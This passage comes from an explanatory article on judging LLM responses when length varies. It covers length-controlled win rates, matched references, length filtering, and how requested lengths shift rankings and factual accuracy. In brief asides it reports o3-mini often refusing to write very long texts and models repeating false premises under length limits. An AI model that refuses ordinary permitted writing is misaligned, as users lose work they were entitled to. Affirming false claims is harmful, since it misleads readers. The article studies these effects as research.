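Hu and colleagues also tested both approaches against human judgments. They split the 805 AlpacaEval comparisons into eight parts and randomly assigned each part to five of their 25 participants, who saw the two responses in random order. The tested responses came from three models under three prompts: concise, detailed, and an "enhanced" prompt that asked for a detailed, relevant and logical response.

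Human judges and GPT-4 compared these responses first with GPT-4's default responses, then with AdapAlpaca's references of similar length. The table shows win rates as percentages, with the difference from the human judges' win rate for the same type of reference in brackets.

| Responses | People, default reference | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, matched reference | GPT-4, matched reference |
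| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, concise | 10.81 | 15.96 (+5.15) | 35.16 (+24.35) | 29.56 | 28.44 (−1.12) |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 (+4.22) | 54.13 (−7.48) | 56.02 | 55.36 (−0.66) |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.70 | 70.16 (+3.46) | 49.37 (−17.33) | 58.88 | 57.81 (−1.07) |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.67 | 11.10 (+5.43) | 25.73 (+20.06) | 7.24 | 6.10 (−1.14) |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.12 | 50.80 (+4.68) | 38.62 (−7.50) | 41.99 | 42.98 (+0.99) |
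| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.48 | 56.50 (+3.02) | 42.59 (−10.89) | 51.63 | 50.89 (−0.74) |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.24 | 13.20 (+3.96) | 31.03 (+21.79) | 8.56 | 7.40 (−1.16) |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.52 | 42.70 (−2.82) | 38.50 (−7.02) | 39.97 | 38.92 (−1.05) |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.61 | 48.87 (+2.26) | 40.62 (−5.99) | 43.18 | 44.01 (+0.83) |

(The differences here come from the win rates themselves. Hu and colleagues print −0.78 instead of −0.66 for GPT-4's detailed responses, and give the −1.07 below it the wrong sign.)

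The average absolute difference is 3.9 points for the raw win rate, 13.6 for the length-controlled win rate and 1.0 with matched references. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable and that AdapAlpaca agrees with people, but neither conclusion follows as directly as it seems to.

The people whose judgments are in the first column saw responses of very different lengths and were free to prefer the longer one. The length-controlled score estimates the verdict with that influence removed, so some gap between the two numbers is intended. The adjustment raises the score of GPT-4's concise responses from 16 to 35 percent, and we can't use the people's 10.8 percent to judge whether 19 points is the right amount.

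The people's verdicts on matched pairs are a fairer standard, because those pairs were closer in length. The average error of the length-controlled score falls from 13.6 to 8.3 points when measured against them. The score is within 4 points of these verdicts for all three sets of detailed responses, but 18 and 22 points too high for the concise responses of Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. This standard is flawed too, because lengths can still differ widely within AdapAlpaca's lowest band, but errors that large suggest that the adjustment gives very short responses too much credit.

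Dubois and colleagues themselves used unadjusted human votes as a standard when they reported the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena. Their result and Hu and colleagues' can both be right, because Dubois and colleagues measured how well the adjustment ordered 38 models, while Hu and colleagues measured how one model's score changed under different prompts. An adjustment can improve the order of models and still overcorrect when a model's responses are much longer or shorter than usual.

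### Why agreement on matched pairs doesn't clear the judge

With matched references, GPT-4's win rates were within 1.2 points of the people's in all nine cases. If GPT-4 and the people had disagreed at random on a fifth of the 805 pairs, the gap would typically have been larger, at about 1.6 points.

But verbosity bias has little opportunity to appear when the lengths match. A judge that strongly prefers longer responses will agree with an unbiased person when neither response is noticeably longer. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the matched comparison works, but it is little help in predicting how the same judge would behave if the lengths differed.

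GPT-4 and the people can also produce the same win rate while disagreeing on many individual pairs, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the total. If each prefers the tested response in 56 of 100 pairs, they could in principle disagree on as many as 88. An evaluator has to compare the verdicts pair by pair to rule this out.

People may share the bias as well, in which case agreeing with them doesn't make the judge unbiased.

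### How much of a training gain is length

In Hu and colleagues' results for DPO, the choice of method changes a practical conclusion. Matching the references in length reduced the three Tülu 2 models' percentage-point gains by a sixth to a third.

Percentage points understate how much the gain shrinks with matched references, because every model starts from a higher win rate with them. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 3.60 to 8.33 percent on AlpacaEval, which more than doubles its odds of winning, but from 5.84 to only 9.04 percent on AdapAlpaca.

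| Tülu 2 size (parameters) | Odds of winning multiplied by, default references | Odds of winning multiplied by, matched references | Share of the gain in log-odds that matching removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 2.4 | 1.6 | 47% |
| 13 billion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 44% |
| 70 billion | 2.3 | 1.8 | 33% |

On the log-odds scale, which the length-controlled regression uses, matching removes between a third and almost half of the gain, but DPO still improves all three models. The proportion due to length depends on the scale as well as on the references, and the problem with AdapAlpaca's 200-word boundary affects both versions of the calculation.

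### Keeping only pairs of similar length

A third option is to collect ordinary responses and keep only the pairs that happen to be similar in length. This requires no regression and no new responses. *SERL* applies such a filter during training and also gives the winning response a larger reward if it is shorter than the losing one.

Two studies from 2026 show how the filter can change a result. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied how much safety training reduces the usefulness of responses in different languages. They used harmless requests that look dangerous to compare four models with versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They measured the loss of usefulness in each language by how often GPT-5 mini preferred the modified version.

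For Gemma 3, this penalty was on average 19.3 points higher in five other languages than in English, and for Qwen2.5 it was 10.9 points higher. Yoon and colleagues then kept only the 66 percent of pairs in which the longer response was at most about 1.5 times as long as the shorter one. The differences shrank by about 30 percent, to 13.3 and 8.0 points. They conclude that part of the original difference came from longer responses being more informative, and that the rest doesn't depend on length.

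The length data help explain the reduction. In English, the modified Gemma 3's responses were typically 0.71 times as long as the original's, while in the other languages the two models' responses were about the same length. A preference for longer responses would therefore have hurt the modified version mainly in English, making the drawbacks of safety training look smaller there.

The filter may also have removed some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. A refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, so pairs in which only one model refused are likely to fall outside the band, even though refusing a harmless request is a loss for the user. The remaining pairs may also cover different prompts in each language. Filtering by length creates the same selection problem as the compliant-only win rate.

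The second study, *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chacón Sartori and García, 2026), compared ways of choosing evidence for an AI system that answers questions about scientific papers. Every method used the same candidate passages, the same answering model and a cap of 300 tokens per answer. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the answers. Before the judging began, Chacón Sartori and García registered a plan to repeat the analysis on pairs of answers that differed by at most 200 characters, roughly 30 words. The table shows how often their method beat a simple baseline that picks the most similar passages first.

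| Largest difference allowed (characters) | Computer science (%) | Materials science (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 400 | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| 300 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| 200 (registered in advance) | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| 100 | 50.9 | 58.7 |
| 50 | 44.8 | 54.8 |

In the registered band, the advantage disappears in computer science and mostly remains in materials science, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that the fields differ. Each field had 200 questions, and only about half of the pairs fell within 200 characters. The 95 percent interval for computer science's 50.0 percent is 39.8 to 60.4, which includes the original 57.4. The interval for materials science is 46.4 to 65.2.

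Chacón Sartori and García also point out that better evidence may give the answering model more material to use. If responses are longer because the method worked, keeping only pairs of similar length discards some of the questions on which the method helped most. Registering the band did prevent a different problem, since a researcher free to choose among the six bands could report a result for computer science anywhere from 45 to 57 percent.

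Dubois and colleagues tried a related method that keeps all the pairs. It averages the win rate for responses longer than the reference with the win rate for shorter ones. This length-balanced win rate was less sensitive to length than the raw one, but the truncation trick raised it by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the length-controlled win rate. When nearly all of a model's responses are shorter than the reference, the few longer ones determine half of the score.

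### When adjustment is the only practical choice

An evaluator can't always state a length. On Arena, people write their own prompts and vote on the responses, so the evaluator can only adjust for length afterwards. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena has shown ratings with "style control" by default since May 2025. The regression used for these ratings includes response length and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages.

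Such an adjustment can change a ranking considerably, and the clearest example comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 models by ten or more places, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. These changes are the combined effect of all the features. Longer responses also tend to contain more lists and bold text, and adding length and language to the regression reduced the estimated advantage of bold text by almost half.

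Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and length-adjusted rankings with other benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures capability better. They warn that controlling for length can remove useful information about quality, and recommend publishing both rankings side by side. Researchers who train models sometimes do this already. For example, *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both raw and adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

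Publishing both win rates is useful because the difference between them shows whether length matters. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), they were within one or two points of each other. This is unsurprising because the source text largely determines a translation's length. An evaluator who sees such a small difference has little reason to rewrite the prompts. According to the same paper, the adjustment needs about 400 items per comparison, so it doesn't suit a small test set.

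Researchers can also use the adjustment to test a conclusion without collecting new verdicts. To check whether their method of shortening responses had preserved quality, Weng and colleagues applied the length control built into Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of difficult prompts, to verdicts they already had. On the hard prompts, the model with the length bonus scored 17.3 and the one trained for quality alone scored 16.6, with overlapping intervals.

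### What each method assumes, costs and answers

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State a length | The length suits the prompts, and compliant responses are close enough in length | New responses from every model, preferably new references, and a rule for violations | Which model writes better at this length? |
| Length-controlled win rate | Length deserves no credit, its effect has the fitted shape, and enough pairs are similar in length | Little computation, but about 400 comparisons or more | How would the models' usual responses do if length had no influence on the verdict? |
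| Match the reference to the response | The references are equally good at every length | A set of references for each length band | How good are a model's usual responses for their length? |
| Keep pairs of similar length | The discarded pairs would have given similar results | A third to a half of the data in the two 2026 studies | Which model does better when both happen to write about the same amount? |

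Stating a length is the best choice when the evaluator controls the prompts and knows roughly how long the responses should be. It is the only method in the table that shows what each model would write at the same length. Statistical adjustment is better for analysing existing votes and for studying default behaviour, provided the evaluator also publishes the unadjusted result.

Stating a length and adjusting statistically often work better together than either does alone. An evaluator can state a length, then fit the regression to the compliant responses to adjust for the remaining length differences. The correction is then small, so errors in its assumptions have less effect. Similarly, Chacón Sartori and García combined a cap with a filter because a cap alone doesn't make answers equally long.

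The evaluator has to remove the forced losses before fitting the regression. Otherwise, every response over the limit counts as a loss, and the regression may show a bias against long responses that the judge never saw. The evaluator also has to re-estimate φ rather than reuse the value from ordinary AlpacaEval, because the length term divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of those differences. A gap of 30 words is 0.2 standard deviations when σ is 150 words, but 2 when a strict length requirement has reduced σ to 15.

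Another useful combination is to compare many models on their usual responses, with raw and adjusted scores, and then test the two or three best at a stated length. If a model leads on the adjusted score but loses at 200 words, it may write well at its usual length but poorly when it has to be brief. The adjusted score could also be wrong because few of the model's responses were close to the reference in length. The evaluator can check the second explanation first, since the response lengths are already on file.

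## Deciding how far the result holds at other lengths

A result at one requested length may not hold at others. A model that wins 55 percent of its comparisons at 200 words might win only 45 percent at 600. The result also doesn't reflect the length the model would choose on its own.

### Choosing a length is a separate skill

Models often write too much when no length is stated, even if they can write concisely. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), models that accept images wrote critiques three to seven times as long as people's when the prompt stated no length. When the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words, the models' average lengths were between 48 and 118 words. Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 stayed within the requested range on every critique, so they could be brief when asked.

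Models also differ in how far their default responses exceed the length of the target answer. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared the two across several question sets. GPT-3 models mostly wrote one to three times as much as the target answer, GPT-4 and Llama 2 three to ten times as much, and Llama 3.1 often more than ten times as much. An evaluator who asks all of them for 50 words won't see this difference, but users who don't state a length would often notice it.

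A cap still leaves part of the choice to the model, which a narrow target mostly removes.

### How quality changes with the requested length

LIFEBench, by Zhang and colleagues, provides the broadest data on whether a result holds at other lengths. GPT-4o scored the quality of responses to 200 English tasks that asked for an exact length, without penalizing responses that missed it. The scores cover about 20 responses per model at each of ten lengths.

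Most of the 20 models scored poorly at the shortest lengths, partly because the criteria rewarded breadth and depth. They scored best at 512 or 1,024 words. At longer lengths, 11 models declined slightly, usually by less than a point out of 10, and six returned to their peak score at 8,192 words. The table shows the average score across the five criteria for five of the models.

| Model | 1,024 words | 2,048 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words |
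| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.16 | 9.47 | 8.79 | 9.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.48 | 9.07 | 9.01 | 8.89 |
| GPT-4o | 9.27 | 9.08 | 9.04 | 8.99 |
| o3-mini | 8.69 | 8.58 | 8.23 | 4.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.20 | 7.23 | 7.20 | 7.34 |

DeepSeek-R1 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1,024 words, trails it at 2,048, leads again at 4,096 and trails again at 8,192. Real differences in ability would probably not alternate like this. Each number is based on about 20 responses, so the swaps are most likely noise.

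o3-mini's score drops too much for that explanation to hold. The model leads Mistral 7B by 1.5 points at 1,024 words and trails it by 2.7 at 8,192, because it often refused to write texts that long. In this case the requested length does change which model is better, though because of refusals rather than worse writing.

Most models also missed the longest requested lengths by a wide margin. The last column therefore shows how good their responses were when they were asked for 8,192 words, but it doesn't show how well they write at that length.

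### Factual accuracy under a length instruction

A length instruction can also change whether a response is true. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with questions based on satirical articles and other misleading sources. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model answered that Italy did, under a secret agreement. A good response would have rejected the premise, or at least not repeated the invented claim as fact.

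The researchers sent each model 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish. About half had a neutral instruction or none, and the rest asked for a brief answer. Three LLM judges decided by majority whether each response repeated the misinformation. Asking for brevity made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 84 to 64 percent and GPT-4o's from 74 to 63 percent, so Gemini's lead shrank from ten points to one. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effect.

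Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that refuting a false claim takes more space than accepting it. This is plausible when a model is told to answer "in a few words". But Phare never stated a word count and left out reasoning models, so its results don't show how a 200-word cap would affect a current model.

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) did state word counts. They wrote 300 requests that each contain a false premise, such as a request to discuss the controversy over OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2019, and counted how often models accepted the premise without any sign of doubt. Adding a length limit raised this rate from 1.3 to 17.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 3.3 to 24.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.7 to 9.0 percent for GPT-5.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero.

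They then varied the length limit. The table shows how often each model accepted the false premise. Every prompt in this second test also hinted that the user wanted no extra commentary, which raises these rates.

| Length limit (words) | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 200 | 23.7% | 19.3% | 27.0% | 29.7% |
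| 1,000 | 37.0% | 15.0% | 25.7% | 42.0% |
| 3,000 | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |
| None | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |

GPT-5.1 and Grok made fewer errors as the word limit rose, as expected if lack of space were the only cause. But Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more false premises at 3,000 words than at 50. For those two models, stating a length seems to matter in itself, perhaps because a model that has to fill 3,000 words focuses on the task and elaborates on the premise.

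The differences between models also depend on the length limit. Gemini and Grok score about the same at 50 words but are 20 points apart at 3,000. An evaluator who cares about accuracy should therefore add some prompts with known false premises, run them with and without the stated length, and score the responses against an answer key. A judge given only two fluent 200-word responses may miss the error in both.

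### Evidence that rankings change

No published study seems to have measured how the judged win rates of several models change with the requested length. The closest evidence comes from questions with a correct answer.

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four open models on three sets of problems with budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B solved 62.4 percent of the problems within 256 tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B solved 48.6 percent. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS solved 92.3 percent, more than any other model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, led at 512 tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B led at 1,024. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) also found that ordinary models can beat reasoning models when the budget is small.

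In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's experiment, however, the software cut off responses at the token budget, and those responses counted as wrong, so a model could lose simply by taking longer to reach its answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems with a budget of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led when cut-off responses counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems that all four models had finished. For the same reason, a win rate that counts non-compliant responses as losses can disagree with one calculated only from compliant responses.

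In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) put the length limit in the prompt. He asked seven models for brief responses to 115 problems on which small models had done better than large ones, with limits of under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the small models' fell by 3. The small models went from leading by 13 points to trailing by 8 on GSM8K, and from leading by 27 to trailing by 16 on a set of science questions.

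These reversals are weaker evidence than they look. Hakim picked the problems because small models had done better on them, and part of that lead was probably luck, so it would probably have shrunk under almost any new wording of the prompt. The two reversals also rest on only 13 and 11 problems.

A medical benchmark appears to show the opposite. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, default and detailed responses to clinical cases, and scored them against lists of points written by physicians. The score, out of a maximum of 1, rose by 0.058 for each additional 1,000 characters. When the researchers used this figure to adjust ten models' scores for length, the ranking stayed the same on real laboratory reports and changed only a little on simpler cases.

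But that adjustment assumes that every model gains equally from extra length, so it gives the ten models the same ranking at every length. The result suggests that differences in length didn't produce most of the ranking, but it can't show whether the ranking would really be the same at 100 words and at 600.

### An experiment that would settle it

An evaluator can test for ranking changes directly:

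1. Choose prompts that allow both short and long responses, and write a version of each for 100, 200, 400 and 600 words.
2. Have the reference model write a new response to every version.
3. Collect several responses per version from each tested model and keep the compliant ones, so that violations don't change the set of prompts from one length to the next.
4. Judge every pair in both orders, and plot each model's compliant-only win rate against the requested length.

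Testing four lengths is better than testing two because quality may not rise or fall steadily as length increases. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of three reasoning models rose with output length and then fell.

The table gives invented results for two models on 400 prompts.

| Requested length (words) | Model A | Model B | A's lead (points) |
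| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 58% | 49% | +9 |
| 200 | 55% | 50% | +5 |
| 400 | 51% | 53% | −2 |
| 600 | 47% | 55% | −8 |

Model A is good at picking the two or three points that matter, and B adds more substance when it has room. The curves cross at roughly 330 words. The references also have more space at 600 words, so A's decline from 58 to 47 percent doesn't mean that A writes worse at that length. The comparison between A and B is sound at each length because both are compared with the same references.

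To test the crossing, the evaluator calculates A's lead at each length L from the scores on the individual prompts:

$$D(L) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_{A,i}(L)-s_{B,i}(L)\big)$$

With 400 prompts, the margin of error for D is about 7 points if the two models' results are unrelated. The leads at 100 and 600 words are both larger than that, so the leading model really does change between those lengths. The leads at 200 and 400 words could be due to chance.

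A claim that the ranking of two models reverses needs a clear lead for A at one length and a clear lead for B at another. If A led by 17 points at 100 words and the two tied at 600, the requested length would clearly matter, but B would not have led at either length. The evaluator should name the two lengths in advance, because ten models make 45 pairs, and some will switch order by chance.

Verbosity bias can also produce a false crossing. With a tolerance of 10 percent, compliant responses can differ by 20 words at a requested length of 100 but by 120 at 600. Suppose B's responses average 60 words more than A's at 600. A judge with a bias of 0.5 per 100 words would give B an advantage of about 7.5 points, which is nearly all of its lead. The evaluator should compare the models' average lengths at 600 words and, if they differ, repeat the comparison at that length with a narrower tolerance.

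### Lengths that match real use

Most evaluators can't test enough lengths to draw a full curve, so they have to pick a few. As with a single length, the best guide is the intended use. A voice assistant speaking at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute takes 40 seconds to read out 100 words, which is already long for an answer to a simple question. A response on a phone might run to 200 words before the reader has to scroll much, and a short report to 600 or more. These numbers are guesses, and an evaluator with a real product should replace them with data.

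Human answers to similar requests are one source for choosing a requested length. For example, the Reddit replies that Krishnappa and colleagues used for comparison had a median of 17 words, far below the 50-word cap they gave the models. Logs of a chatbot's past responses are a poor source because they only show how long the model's responses usually are. If the model usually writes five times as much as people need, a requested length based on its logs will be five times too long.

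The prompts should also match the use. People ask a voice assistant about opening times and a report-writing tool about market trends, so pairing every prompt with every length produces some strange requests. That is acceptable in an experiment on crossing curves, because the prompts have to stay constant. When choosing a model for a product, it is better to collect separate prompts for each use.

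### Combining several lengths into one score

The obvious way to combine the results is a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_{L} w_L\,W(L), \qquad \sum_{L} w_L = 1$$

Suppose 50 percent of requests come from voice users who get 100 words, 30 percent from phone users who get 200, and 20 percent from people who want a 600-word report. The evaluator could weight each length by its share of requests or its share of all the words users read.

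| Weights for 100, 200 and 600 words | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of requests: 50%, 30%, 20% | 54.9% | 50.5% |
| Share of words: 22%, 26%, 52% | 51.5% | 52.4% |

The usage is the same in both rows, but the leading model changes. Both weightings are valid. The first gives a report the same weight as a quick question, and the second gives it six times as much. An evaluator might also weight by how serious the consequences of a bad response would be.

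A benchmark always has weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. In the clinical benchmark, the weights came from how many points each kind of task carried: standardised cases contributed 48.9 percent of the available points, real laboratory reports 42.8 percent and multiple-choice questions on guidelines 8.3 percent. Baichuan-M4 came first overall, but a hospital that wanted help with laboratory reports would have done better with OpenEvidence, which scored 0.447 on them compared with Baichuan-M4's 0.374. Zhao and colleagues warn that a single aggregate score can hide differences that matter for a particular use.

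The same objection applies to an average over lengths. With equal weights on all four lengths in the invented experiment, A scores 52.8 percent and B 51.8 percent, which makes the models look interchangeable. An average is still useful if one model has to handle every use, but it should appear next to the separate win rates, with the weights stated, so that readers can apply their own. If the product can use two models, the average isn't needed. Sending voice and phone requests to A and reports to B would give 56.5 percent under the first weighting, better than either model alone.

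### Running the prompts without a length as well

Many users never state a length, so an evaluator should also run the original prompts and let every model, including the reference model, choose its own length. This tests how well each model chooses a length, but it also brings back verbosity bias.

Suppose A wins 46 percent of these comparisons and B wins 57 percent, although A wins 55 percent at 200 words. The gap between A's two results has several possible causes. A may choose unsuitable lengths. Its usual responses may be short and good, but lose to longer ones because of the judge's verbosity bias. B may also do better without a limit because the limit makes its responses worse, as it did for some models on false premises.

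| Possible cause | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| The judge rewards longer responses | Test the judge with padded pairs, and compare the raw and length-controlled win rates |
| The length instruction makes a model write worse | Count the words in its usual response, ask for that number, and judge the new response against the usual one |
| The model chooses unsuitable lengths | Have people who know the intended use compare its usual response with one it wrote to a suitable length |

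In the second check, the two responses are about equally long, so if the usual response wins clearly more than half the time, the instruction is making the model's responses worse. The third check compares a model only with itself, so differences in ability between models can't affect the result.

An evaluator can test more directly how well a model chooses a length by describing the setting without giving a number, for example by saying that the user is driving and will hear the response read aloud. A 400-word response would be too long for that setting, even if it were well written.

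A model's poor choice of length matters less when the developer or user specifies one. Developers who put a length in their product's instructions can mostly ignore the result of a comparison with no requested length. For a general chatbot, whose users rarely mention length, that result should carry more weight than any score at a fixed number of words.
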